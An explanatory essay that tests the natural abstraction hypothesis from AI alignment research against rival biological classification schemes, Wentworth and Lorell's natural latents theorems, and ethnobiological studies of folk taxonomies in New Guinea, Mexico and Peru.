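# Rival classifications of living things as evidence about natural abstractions

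## What are the rival classifications, and what is a natural abstraction?

Biological classification is the sorting of living things into groups. People everywhere do it, but biologists, who do it systematically, have never settled on a single rule. They can group organisms by ancestry, form, what their parts do, or their place in nature, and organisms grouped together under one rule are often separated under another.

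The natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from research on AI safety, holds that many different learners studying the same world will arrive at much the same concepts. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that a wide range of learners would come to use. Biology offers a test of the hypothesis because many people have sorted the same organisms over the centuries, for very different reasons. The organisms themselves may be the reason some of these categories match, but a defender of the hypothesis needs to explain why others clash.

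### Five animals, sorted four ways

Take a dolphin, a bluefin tuna, a great white shark, a cow and a penguin.

A phylogenetic scheme groups organisms by ancestry. The dolphin and the cow are the closest pair. Both are mammals, and whales and dolphins evolved within the order of hoofed mammals that includes cattle and hippopotamuses. The penguin is their next closest relative, since birds and mammals share an ancestor that lived on land more than 300 million years ago. The tuna is more distantly related, and the shark is the most distant. A tuna is therefore more closely related to a cow than to a shark, which surprises most people when they first learn it.

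A morphological scheme groups living things by form. By outward shape, the dolphin, the tuna and the shark go together because each has a torpedo-shaped body, a fin on the back, a pair of fins in front and a broad tail. The penguin is streamlined too, but it has feathers, a beak and feet, and the cow resembles none of them. The grouping depends heavily on which features the classifier picks. Someone who dissects the animals will find finger bones inside the dolphin's flipper and may well group it with the cow instead.

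A functional scheme groups living things by what their traits do. If the function is breathing, the tuna and the shark go together because they draw oxygen from water through gills, while the dolphin, the cow and the penguin breathe air with lungs. If the function is keeping warm, all five can be grouped together. Dolphins, cows and penguins heat their whole bodies, while bluefin tuna and great white sharks keep parts of theirs warmer than the sea around them by passing heat from the blood leaving their swimming muscles to the blood entering them. Most other fish cannot do this.

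An ecological scheme groups animals by role and habitat. Four of the five animals hunt in the sea and one grazes on land, so this scheme puts the penguin in the same group as the shark.

| Scheme | Feature compared | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetic | Ancestry, cut at the level of mammals and birds | dolphin and cow; penguin; tuna; shark |
| Morphological | Outward body shape | dolphin, tuna and shark; penguin; cow |
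| Functional | Means of breathing | dolphin, cow and penguin; tuna and shark |
| Ecological | Feeding role and habitat | dolphin, tuna, shark and penguin; cow |

No two animals share a group in every row. The tuna and the shark come closest, sharing a group in three of the four rows and separated only by ancestry. The cow never shares a group with either, but that depends on where the classifier cuts the family tree, which has branches within branches and no privileged level. A cut closer to the root groups the tuna with the cow, because both are vertebrates with bony skeletons, and excludes the shark.

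### Clades, homology and convergent evolution

Biologists who classify by ancestry look for clades. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so a single cut through the family tree removes all of it and nothing else. Mammals form a clade, and so do birds.

Fish, in the everyday sense, do not form a clade, which is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Land vertebrates descend from fleshy-finned fishes, whose other living descendants are the lungfishes and the coelacanths, and a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a tuna. Any common ancestor of the tuna and the shark is therefore also an ancestor of the cow, the penguin and the dolphin. A group of fish that excludes these animals is defined partly by ancestry and partly by a decision to leave out the descendants that moved onto land. Biologists call such a group paraphyletic. The word "fish" is still useful to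 anglers and cooks, and writers on the philosophy of categories have argued at length over whether it could reasonably cover dolphins.

Two further terms describe why organisms resemble each other. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. The dolphin's flipper, the cow's foreleg and the penguin's wing all have a single bone in the upper limb, a pair below it, and then the bones of the wrist and digits, a plan inherited from an early four-limbed ancestor. Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. The stiff, flattened paddles of the dolphin and the penguin are convergent because each evolved separately after its lineage had returned to the water. The limbs are therefore homologous as forelimbs but convergent as paddles, so whether the two animals "share" the trait depends on how it is described.

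Systematists, who reconstruct ancestry, use the term homoplasy for traits that look alike but arose independently. Inference's *Grasping for Groups* explains that homoplasy is a problem for them because it leads them to group organisms incorrectly. Biologists who study adaptation call the same phenomenon convergence and find it useful, because when a form has arisen several times, they can often infer what forces drove it to appear. They have to correct for shared ancestry, which is the pattern systematists look for. If ten related species all inherited a trait from one ancestor, the trait evolved only once, and a researcher who counts ten cases overstates the evidence.

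A systematist and a biologist who studies adaptation can agree on all the facts about the dolphin and still group it differently, which suggests that some of the conflict between schemes has little to do with error.

### The hypothesis in three parts

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an account of six months' work on the idea, divides it into three claims.

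For most physical systems, the information that matters "far away" fits into a summary much smaller than the system. "Far away" can mean distant in space or time, or many causal steps removed. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth used the example of a water bottle on a table. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10²³), yet about six numbers fix its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the theory, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse does not need to track the movement of each hair on the cat, because noise soon erases the effects of those movements. It must track the cat's position and direction of movement, which have lasting effects.

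The second claim is that the small summaries that survive at a distance are mostly the ordinary concepts of human thought and language, such as "tree" or "cat". This is separate from the first claim, because a world could be easy to summarise even if its inhabitants divided it into categories in some other way.

The third claim is that a wide variety of learners would use these abstractions too. Wentworth calls this "convergence", but biologists already use that word for something else, so "agreement between learners" is clearer. This is the boldest and vaguest of the three claims. When Filan asked how many kinds of agent it applies to, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet cover the question. On a summary slide for a talk, Wentworth applies the claim to most human concepts, so some may be parochial.

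Wentworth uses chaos to explain why he expects the first claim to hold. If a butterfly's wingbeat can alter the course of a hurricane, then uncertainty about all the world's butterflies destroys most long-range information about hurricanes. A natural abstraction is whatever information survives. Wentworth has proved a related result, the telephone theorem, that information passing outward through successive layers of a system is, in the long run, either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

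One of his arguments for the other two claims concerns how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a rule for recognising apples must answer yes or no for each, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. A learner who started with no preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one, but a baby needs only one or two. Babies must therefore begin with strong expectations about what sort of thing a word can refer to. That seems right, but we can't tell from the argument whether these expectations reflect how the world is organised or how human brains are organised. If they reflect human brains, they would explain why people understand one another but give little reason to expect the same concepts in a different kind of mind.

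The difference matters for AI in two practical ways, according to AXRP's interview. If the hypothesis is true, researchers who look inside a neural network should be able to find representations of concepts they recognise. It would also narrow the problem of describing human values to a machine, since people tend to care about things like trees and windows, and hardly ever about fluctuations in quantum fields. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that have modelled the same environment, possibly using different internal concepts, and ask when one can be sure that its concepts can be translated into the other's. Their answer is a set of mathematical conditions on the concepts. As evidence that translation is often possible in practice, they point out that human language works at all, and that current neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people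 can interpret.

Direct tests have been slower to arrive. Wentworth originally planned to simulate a physical system in detail, compute what information survives at a distance, and check first whether that information is compact and then whether a person would recognise it. To test the third claim, he would train a learner in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the learner. The obvious way to do the computation proved hopeless for any reasonably complex system, and six months went into looking for mathematical shortcuts. Biological classification needs no simulation because the learners are real and records of how they sorted living things already exist, though nobody controlled the conditions under which they learned.

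### Biology as a case study

The suggestion to use biology in this way came up in early 2025, in a discussion of a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the writing on natural abstractions appears. Its author tried to separate two kinds of concept. "Vector", "market" and "agent" seem purely theoretical, since they would be useful even in a universe very unlike ours, while "tree" and "my friend Alice" refer to particular things that exist in ours. The author hoped that an AI limited to theoretical concepts could solve problems in mathematics and engineering without ever reasoning about how to affect the real world. One worry was that there might be no sharp boundary between the two kinds, but the author doubted this, partly because no useful concept seemed to lie between "human" and "agent".

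A commenter offered "animal", or perhaps "organic life", as the missing step, and added that biological systematization, whether phylogenetic, morphological, functional or ecological, would make a useful case study for abstraction "in the wild". The post's author was not persuaded that there was a missing step, because animals and the whole of biological systematization were abstractions over real systems in exactly the same way as Earth's trees. A related pure concept would be "systems generated by genetic selection algorithms". One could add detail to such an algorithm until it reproduced the history of life on Earth, but the author guessed that every concept along the way would still be either a pure concept or an abstraction over real systems. It would occur in many places in the universe, in exactly one, or nowhere.

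The reply doesn't undermine the value of the case study, and its test of recurrence is worth applying to the five animals. "Mammal", understood as a clade, names the descendants of one particular ancestor, so no animal that evolved independently on another planet could be a mammal. Such an animal might still be a "streamlined swimmer" or a "grazer", because those categories don't depend on ancestry. The reply treats biological systematization as one thing, but the four schemes seem to differ on its own test. It also follows that the hypothesis can require, at most, that learners who have studied life on Earth have the concept of a mammal.

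### What disagreement would show

The four conflicting schemes seem to count against the hypothesis, and some critics would expect such conflict. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners settle on the same abstractions, the cause is almost entirely a similarity between the learners, not a fact about the world. On this view, two peoples both have a word for fish because they have the same eyes and appetites. A partial answer appears in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, which concerns the concept of an agent and takes its title from the crab-like body that several lineages of crustaceans evolved independently. Calling a concept subjective explains why observers differ, but not why they agree. Similar eyes and appetites might explain the agreement about fish, but that needs to be checked.

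The schemes might also conflict for a reason that is consistent with the hypothesis. Filan asked Wentworth about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the information that survives depends on the direction one follows, and that different directions can yield different abstractions. Organisms are plausibly like that house. A dolphin's ancestry gives information about its bones, milk and genes, and about those of its relatives. Its speed and diet give information about the squid it eats and the sharks it avoids. Someone who follows the first kind of information will group the dolphin with the cow, while someone who follows the second will group it with the tuna.

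John Maxwell distinguishes a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which there is one definitive set of natural abstractions, from a weaker version, in which learners draw on different parts of a limited stock of useful abstractions. Rival classifications count heavily against the strong version. They fit the weaker one easily, perhaps too easily, since a defender who can add to the stock for every new disagreement can never be shown to be wrong. The weaker version has content only if the stock is small and separate learners who draw on the same part of it end up with the same groups. We therefore need to ask whether the rival schemes count against the hypothesis or whether each captures something that any learner would find.

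## What would make a biological category natural in the mathematical sense?

To decide whether a classification scheme captures something any learner would find, we need a test that does not depend on the habits of one kind of learner. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for translating one agent's concepts into another's can serve as such a test.

### Same predictions, different concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's two agents, Alice and Bob, hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule. They make identical predictions about some set of observations but may explain them in different ways. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a simple case where Alice treats a list of numbers as independent rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. They would give the same odds on any bet about the numbers, so no bet could show that they think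 differently. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the problem that two theories can agree on everything testable and still have quite different contents.

A latent is an unobserved variable that an agent uses to explain its observations. Alice's latent is the bias of the die. Many biological categories are also latents. People observe fur, milk and the small bones of the ear, and the unobserved category "mammal" explains why these features tend to occur together.

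A latent satisfies mediation if the observations are independent of one another for anyone who knows the latent. For two observations X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, this means

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ].

If being a mammal fully explained the relationship between an animal's fur and its milk, then someone who knew that an animal was a mammal would learn nothing more about its milk by examining its fur.

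A latent satisfies redundancy if one can recover it from each observation alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which one can recover from any small patch of the bicycle.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer gives the same reading in every part of the container, and if you know that reading, learning the exact motions of the molecules in one part tells you almost nothing more about those in a distant part.

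A natural latent must satisfy both mediation and redundancy, and often no latent does. Mediation sets a minimum on what the latent contains, because it has to account for everything the observations share. Redundancy sets a maximum, because the latent can contain only what every observation reveals. A complete copy of the data satisfies mediation but usually contains too much to satisfy redundancy. A latent with no information satisfies redundancy but usually fails mediation, because it leaves out what the observations share.

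### Why natural latents translate

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Suppose Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation. Alice could compute her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and always get the same answer. Once Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. But the answers still always match, and two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

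If both agents use natural latents, the theorem applies in each direction, so each latent determines the other. The two latents then carry the same information and differ only in their labels, like the Latin and English names of one group of animals. If only Alice's latent is natural, Bob's still determines it but may contain much more information.

The converse also holds. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use, as long as it satisfies mediation. Bob could use the first observation, X₁, as his latent. This satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are redundancy. Among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural latents therefore come with the guarantee.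 A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post about the paper pointed out that one has to assume mediation on Alice's side too. Otherwise Alice could use a category that includes everything, which would translate perfectly without explaining anything.

The guarantee is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a learner may be able to work out a concept without ever using it. A taxonomist who memorises one gene sequence for each animal has all the information needed to work out each animal's lineage, but may never have formed the concept of a lineage. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument for why learners would use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, which suits a learner with limited memory. It is also the largest that satisfies redundancy, which suits a learner who cannot rely on any single piece of evidence. The argument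 is plausible, but it isn't a theorem, and they describe the question as outside the paper's main focus.

### Two lineages and two habitats

A toy world shows what the mathematics implies for rival classifications. Every animal in it belongs to one of two lineages, mammals or ray-finned fishes, and lives in one of two habitats, water or land. The four combinations are equally common. A dolphin, a cow and a tuna represent three of them, and a mudskipper, which spends much of its life out of water on mudflats, can stand for the fish that live on land.

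The lineage L and the habitat H are independent, and each has two equally likely values, so each carries one bit of information. A biologist can identify the lineage from either of two gene regions, G₁ and G₂, and the habitat from either of two body measurements, S₁ and S₂. The gene regions give no information about the habitat, and the body measurements give none about the lineage.

A geneticist who sees only the two gene regions has a natural latent, L, because either region reveals L and L explains everything the regions have in common. A naturalist who sees only the body measurements has a natural latent, H, for the same reasons. The geneticist groups the dolphin with the cow, and the naturalist groups it with the tuna. Neither is mistaken, and the uniqueness result rules out either of them finding a different natural latent in the same observations.

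No latent is natural over all four observations together. L alone fails mediation because the two body measurements still share one bit once the lineage is known. H alone fails mediation because the two gene regions still share one bit once the habitat is known. The pair (L, H) satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because G₁ reveals the lineage but not the habitat, which is one bit. Any other candidate fails too, because a natural latent would have to be recoverable from G₁ alone and from S₁ alone. Since G₁ and S₁ are independent, the reasoning in the proof shows that such a latent would be constant, and a constant can't explain why the two gene regions match.

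In their earlier mathematical work, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that the latent can be recovered when any one observation is missing. The pair (L, H) meets this condition. If the biologist loses G₁, G₂ still supplies the lineage, and losing any one of the other three observations also leaves enough to recover the pair. The main theorem still holds. When Bob's latent is fixed, the observations are independent, so one can alter them one at a time, and since no single alteration affects Alice's latent, no series of them can. Any learner whose latent explains all four observations must therefore have enough information to determine both lineage and habitat. L alone still fails, because the mediation requirement is unchanged.

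The result also depends on how the learner divides the observations. Suppose the biologist treats one gene region and one measurement as a single specimen, and the other region and measurement as a second specimen. Each specimen then reveals both lineage and habitat, and the pair (L, H) passes even the strict test. If the biologist puts all the genes on one side and all the measurements on the other, the two sides share no information and the natural latent is empty.

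| Observations and their division | Kind of redundancy | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ / G₂ | strict | L |
| S₁ / S₂ | strict | H |
| G₁ / G₂ / S₁ / S₂ | strict | none |
| G₁ / G₂ / S₁ / S₂ | all but any one | L and H together |
| G₁ with S₁ / G₂ with S₂ | strict | L and H together |
| G₁ with G₂ / S₁ with S₂ | strict | empty |

Rival schemes can thus be natural latents over different observations of the same animals. Under the weaker test they are also two parts of one larger latent, so whether they compete or combine depends partly on which kind of redundancy one chooses, and that choice is still unsettled. In the discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's non-technical introduction, Wentworth conceded that the strict version is too strong for everyday concepts, since nobody can recognise a dog from one atom. The weaker version is too weak, since one could remove far more than one atom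 and still recognise the dog. Wentworth would like a condition under which most small random samples of the atoms are enough to identify the dog, but the obvious formalisation fails.

A real animal's body carries signs of ancestry as well as habitat, such as the finger bones in the dolphin's flipper. Lineage and habitat are also correlated, since most mammals live on land and most ray-finned fishes in water, and this correlation reduces the conflict between the two schemes. If nine-tenths of the mammals lived on land and nine-tenths of the fishes in water, the information that the body measurements still shared once the lineage was known would fall from 1 bit to about 0.47. If lineage and habitat always went together, it would fall to zero and the two schemes would give the same groups. We should therefore expect rival classifications to disagree most over animals like the dolphin, whose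 habitat is unusual for their lineage.

### Errors, odd individuals and families

Biologists misread genes, so it matters whether the result survives small errors. Suppose that G₁ gives the wrong lineage 1% of the time. Someone who has read it is then left with an average uncertainty about L of

0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that errors of this kind add up instead of multiplying. If G₂ remains reliable, any latent that explains the two gene regions determines the lineage to within about 0.08 bits. If both regions have the same error rate, the figure is about 0.16 bits. More data quickly reduces this uncertainty, and three independent readings of G₁ would leave only about 0.002 bits.

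The theory would apply to almost nothing without some tolerance for error. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* relates the two conditions to older measures from information theory. Peter Gács and János Körner measured how much information one can extract with certainty from either of two variables, and Aaron Wyner measured how much information a third variable needs to explain everything they share. An exact natural latent requires these two amounts to be equal, and for most probability distributions they are not. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* adds that 1% noise is enough to make them differ. In the toy world, a single unreliable gene region reduces the first amount from one bit to zero, while the second stays above 0.9 bits. Lineage is still an excellent approximate latent, but there is no longer an exact one.

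Individual variation causes a similar difficulty. A dog with three legs is a poor guide to the number of legs dogs have, so one cannot always recover the general properties of dogs from a single dog. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by comparing large random sets of dogs, say a thousand in each, which all give nearly the same picture of what dogs are like. They treat whether an animal is a dog as a natural latent over its own features, such as its face, bark and genome, and the general properties of dogs as a natural latent over many dogs. A biological category has to support both latents, and it might support the first well and the second badly.

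Relatedness is harder to deal with. A reader of the same introduction considered a wood containing firs and acacias. Knowing that two plants are trees does not make them independent, because two firs resemble each other in ways that a fir and an acacia do not. "Tree" therefore fails mediation over individual trees. It may still be a natural latent over the kinds of tree, with "fir" and "acacia" each natural over its own members. A family tree of species has the same structure at every level. Dolphins and killer whales share many features that being mammals does not explain, so if "mammal" is a natural latent at all, it is one over the main branches of the mammals and not over all their species at once. This suits a nested classification, but calling a clade natural requires saying which parts of the family tree are being compared.

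### The agents must agree on what they observe

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observations and divide those observations in the same way. They can disagree about anything else. Two geneticists who have sequenced the same regions may satisfy these assumptions, but a geneticist and an ecologist usually won't. In that case, the theorem gives no reason to expect that either could work out the other's categories.

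Two people can make similar predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two strings of a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in 2⁵⁰, or roughly one in a thousand trillion. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because that much evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire string, while Bob's is empty.

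Biologists could be in much the same position. One microbiologist might be convinced that a bacterium's genes descend together, while another is convinced that strains exchange them freely. "Lineage" would then explain nearly everything the genes share for the first, but very little for the second. Some readers of the counterexample did not think it counted against the theory, because a little decisive evidence should sometimes change a scientist's concepts completely. The theory can also be partly repaired by constructing the latents in a particular way that limits how far they can differ, although the limit becomes looser as the number of observations grows.

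### The colour camera

*Abstractions are not Natural* turns the need for shared observations into an objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis. It describes two systems that have the same goals and explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. Only the first forms a concept of blue. Few people would count this against the hypothesis, because the cameras obviously explain the difference. The essay then offers similar excuses for learners that differ in their surroundings, memory or goals.

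Its example for goals is a game on a grid of 36 squares, in which a player moves a cursor and turns squares black or white. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for a white rim and a black centre. If both had to play by a short set of rules, the first would probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "centre", although they see the same grid and have the same abilities. This is only a thought experiment, but it is hard to imagine the players doing anything else. If the hypothesis covers only learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the empty claim that identical learners agree.

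In the toy world, the naturalist without a DNA sequencer has the black-and-white camera. No theorem promises that this naturalist will discover the lineages.

Wentworth answered in the comments and accepted only one of the four excuses, that the learners must inhabit mostly the same environment. Wentworth said that learners with different senses must be more capable to reach agreement, but that people eventually found the concepts of radio waves and ultraviolet light useful without being able to see either. A failure to agree among learners with different goals or constraints would, in Wentworth's view, be a standard way to refute the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward general-purpose abilities and the learners acquire them. The history of taxonomy gives this reply some support. Naturalists could not read genes until the twentieth century, and when sequencing arrived they adopted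 it and revised many of their groups.

Wentworth makes a different claim about agents that, like the players of the grid game, are not general-purpose learners. Each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and a weaker agent uses only some of them. Its needs and senses affect which ones it uses but don't create new ones. On this view, two peoples might differ over whether to have a category for mammals, but we should not find a continuous range of slightly different mammal categories. One could test this by looking at where people draw the boundary of "fish". It would support the claim if some people included whales, others left them out, and hardly anyone drew the line elsewhere, while widely scattered boundaries would count against it.

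### How large is the stock?

Wentworth and Lorell expect a discrete set because of how clustering algorithms work. A typical algorithm assigns each animal to the nearest cluster, recalculates what the members of each cluster have in common, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It can settle on more than one answer, but usually only on a few. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to taking books off a shelf that the environment has stocked. They also expect much the same clusters whichever features one starts from, so genomes and outward appearance would both yield a cluster of dogs.

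One reader objected that someone who knows to look at fur, bark and genomes already has a good idea of what dogs are. Wentworth agreed that choosing features is a separate problem from the circularity of clustering, and relied on the claim that most reasonable choices lead to the same clusters. The physicist Satosi Watanabe had proved that some choice is unavoidable, because any two objects are equally similar if every possible property counts the same. Wentworth's argument therefore depends on how often different features lead to the same clusters. They do for dogs, but a dolphin's genes and outline lead to different ones. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge exceptions and regard them as unusual, and biologists can check whether they are.

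A discrete set may also be enormous. Another reader noted that the dogs in any subset of a group have something in common beyond being dogs, such as grey fur and three legs, and that each subset could have its own latent. A group of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets. Mediation and redundancy don't explain why people have a word for dogs but none for grey three-legged dogs, so some further principle must.

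Maxwell distinguishes between a unique set of abstractions and a limited stock of useful ones. The theorem establishes uniqueness for one set of observations, divided in one way. It does not limit how many sets of observations are worth making, so it cannot show that the stock is small. Someone who uses natural latents to defend the weaker hypothesis, that the stock is limited, should name the observations over which each classification is natural before looking at how learners classify, so that the hypothesis remains open to refutation.

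### What agreement has to rule out

Learners can agree for reasons that have little to do with how the world is organised. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often arrive at the same concepts, but attributes this to similar pressures and data. It compares concepts to the body shape that sharks and dolphins evolved separately. Both needed to move fast through water, and both started with a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but look very different. Similarly, two learners might share a concept because both have some built-in feature, and a learner without that feature might never form the concept.

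A commenter replied that the dispute depends on which pressures one counts. Every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory, so agreement would be as strong as evidence as anyone could want if it depended only on those pressures, and weaker if it needed anything more. *An Ontology of Representations* raises the issue of data, arguing that AI systems become alike because they all learn about the world through human instruments and theories. Wentworth and Lorell, by contrast, count the similarity between the internal representations of different neural networks as evidence of shared concepts.

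How strongly an agreement supports the hypothesis depends on how likely the agreement would have been if the hypothesis were false. Suppose that two students learn zoology from the same textbook and both put whales with the mammals. They would almost certainly have done so whether or not "mammal" was a natural abstraction, so their agreement is almost no evidence that it is one. Shared senses and shared data also weaken the evidence, to the extent that they explain the agreement. Now suppose that two learners with separate sources put the same animals together, and that this was 90% likely if the category was natural and 30% likely if it was not. The odds that the category is natural should then triple.

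The geneticist and the naturalist in the toy world disagree about the dolphin, but this is not evidence against the hypothesis because they made different observations. Disagreement would be strong evidence against it if two capable learners with the same observations, and the same need to explain them, kept settling on categories that neither could work out from the other's.

Few real comparisons fully meet these standards. When two peoples have never met, a match between their names for birds cannot come from one teaching the other, but it could still come from their having the same kind of eyes and similar reasons to look at birds.

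## Do people who have never met sort living things alike?

In 1928 the ornithologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak mountains of western New Guinea with the help of local hunters. Mayr distinguished 137 species. The hunters had 136 names for them, because they used one name for two drab species of warbler. In the 1960s Jared Diamond made a similar comparison among the Fore, a people of New Guinea's eastern highlands. *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) describes the result as a nearly perfect match between the Fore's lowest-level categories of vertebrates and scientific species.

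Neither group had learned its categories from zoologists, so teaching can't explain the match. But species that live side by side are the easiest to tell apart. Mayr called them "nondimensional" species, and Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, explains that an untrained eye can plainly see the gaps between them in form, habits and breeding. Zoologists must also decide whether birds on two distant islands belong to one species, a much harder problem that villagers never need to solve.

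The result for mammals is similar. In 1997, López and colleagues compared the Itza' Maya of the Guatemalan rainforest with college students in rural Michigan. Atran (2002) reports in *Modular and cultural factors in biological understanding* that 36 of the 42 basic Itza' terms for mammals picked out a single biological species, as did 30 of the 40 Michigan terms. Most of those species (25 for the Itza' and 21 for the students) were the only local members of their genus, so there were few close relatives to confuse them with.

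### Plants, and what counts as a match

The match for plants looked much weaker at first. Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven compared 200 plant names used by Tzeltal Maya in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico, with botanical species. They counted only names for categories that were not divided any further. In their 1966 figures, as given in Boster's *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, 41% of the names covered more than one species, 34% matched exactly one, and 25% covered only part of a species. They concluded that the names did not correspond to species in any predictable way. Usefulness seemed to explain the pattern, since the Tzeltal subdivided their crops and lumped together plants of little economic importance.

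By 1973 the same three researchers had reversed their view on essentially the same data, after changing the unit of comparison. Sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn all belong to one species, so the 1966 method counted each as a mismatch, but the broader category "corn" matches the species exactly. The change resolves only the mismatches caused by names that split a species. A name that covers several species still matches botany only if one accepts a genus or a family as a match.

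Eugene Hunn devised a measure of how far folk categories depart from scientific ones. It runs from 0, when every folk category coincides with some scientific group, to 1, the greatest possible mismatch. *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom* (Hunn 1975) describes nine months of fieldwork in one Tzeltal community, where people named individual animals in Tzeltal and Hunn or a specialist identified them by scientific name. The collection included nearly 1,000 invertebrates. The Tzeltal categories for mammals scored 0.07, and those for birds scored even lower in a preliminary calculation.

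Those figures describe an imaginary "omniscient informant" who knows every category that any local group uses consistently. Six people supplied most of the information, and they often disagreed. Hunn credited this informant with five kinds of robin, although no single person recognised all five. The pooled system probably matches zoology better than most villagers' own classifications would.

Wilson and Kemp applied Hunn's measure to bird names in three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa in northern Australia, Tlingit in Alaska and Zapotec in Mexico. A 1974 scientific checklist perfectly matched 55 of 77 Anindilyakwa categories, 76 of 86 Tlingit categories and 51 of 68 Zapotec categories. But a name for a single species automatically counts as a perfect match, so these totals combine agreement about what the species are with agreement about how to group them. The two need to be considered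 separately, because people might recognize the same species and still group them differently.

### Berlin's ranks

Berlin, Breedlove and Raven also proposed in 1973 that peoples everywhere arrange living things in the same few ranks. The core is the generic rank, which has the most categories. These usually have simple names, such as "oak" and "robin", and children learn them first. Hunn compared the proposal with Tzeltal animal names.

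| Rank | English example | Number expected | Tzeltal animal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique beginner | animal | 1, often unnamed | 1, ambiguously named |
| Life form | bird | 5 to 10 | 6 |
| Intermediate | songbird | few, mostly unnamed | 1 named, 40 unnamed |
| Generic | robin | the majority, about 500 | 342 |
| Specific | mountain robin | fewer than generic | 173 |
| Varietal | toy poodle | very few | 0 |

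The fit is good, but Hunn reached six life forms only by counting "snake", "wasp", "fish" and "water bug" as life forms alongside "bird" and "mammal". Even then, 40% of the generic categories belonged to none of them.

The ranks also depend on rules that anthropologists use to infer a category's rank from its name. Boster points out that in English these rules make "dog" a life form like "bird", because hounds, setters and terriers have simple names. People also don't always nest their categories consistently. They call a scrub oak an oak and an oak a tree, but they call a scrub oak a shrub. The anthropologist Robert Randall doubted that people carry the whole hierarchy in their heads. Getting someone to agree that humans eat chickens and chickens eat worms doesn't show that the person has any concept of levels in a food chain.

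People may also recognize many groups that they don't name. Boster calculates that a complete tree of two-way splits over 512 generic categories would have 511 higher groups, but people typically name at most ten life forms. To find out whether they perceive the rest, a researcher has to ask them to sort animals rather than name them.

### Sorting unfamiliar birds

In 1986 Boster, Berlin and John O'Neill showed bird specimens to speakers of Awajún and Wambis, two Jivaroan languages of the Peruvian Amazon, and asked them to identify each one. The specimens included passerines, the order that includes flycatchers, thrushes and tanagers, and birds from other orders, such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers. People often disagreed about a specimen's name, so the researchers scored each pair of birds from 0, if people never gave both the same name, to 1, if people named them identically. The pairs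 that people confused tended to be ones that ornithologists classed as close relatives.

The Awajún and Wambis knew these birds, so they might have agreed with ornithologists only because both groups had studied them. For an experiment published in 1987, Boster therefore recruited American undergraduates who had no formal training in zoology and were unfamiliar with South American birds. Each student sorted 15 passerines and 15 other birds by similarity, in successive groupings until they formed a complete tree. Boster had chosen the two sets so that their scientific classifications had the same structure. The students, the Awajún, the Wambis and the ornithologists agreed to a considerable extent, and they agreed more closely about the non-passerines than about the passerines.

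This difference is some of the best evidence that the organisms themselves contribute to the agreement. The students brought the same vision and habits of thought to both sets, and the trees to be recovered had the same shape, so only the birds differed. Passerines diversified more recently than the other orders, and Boster infers that they give classifiers a less clear pattern to find. Human vision could still play a part, since passerines might differ in ways that people see poorly.

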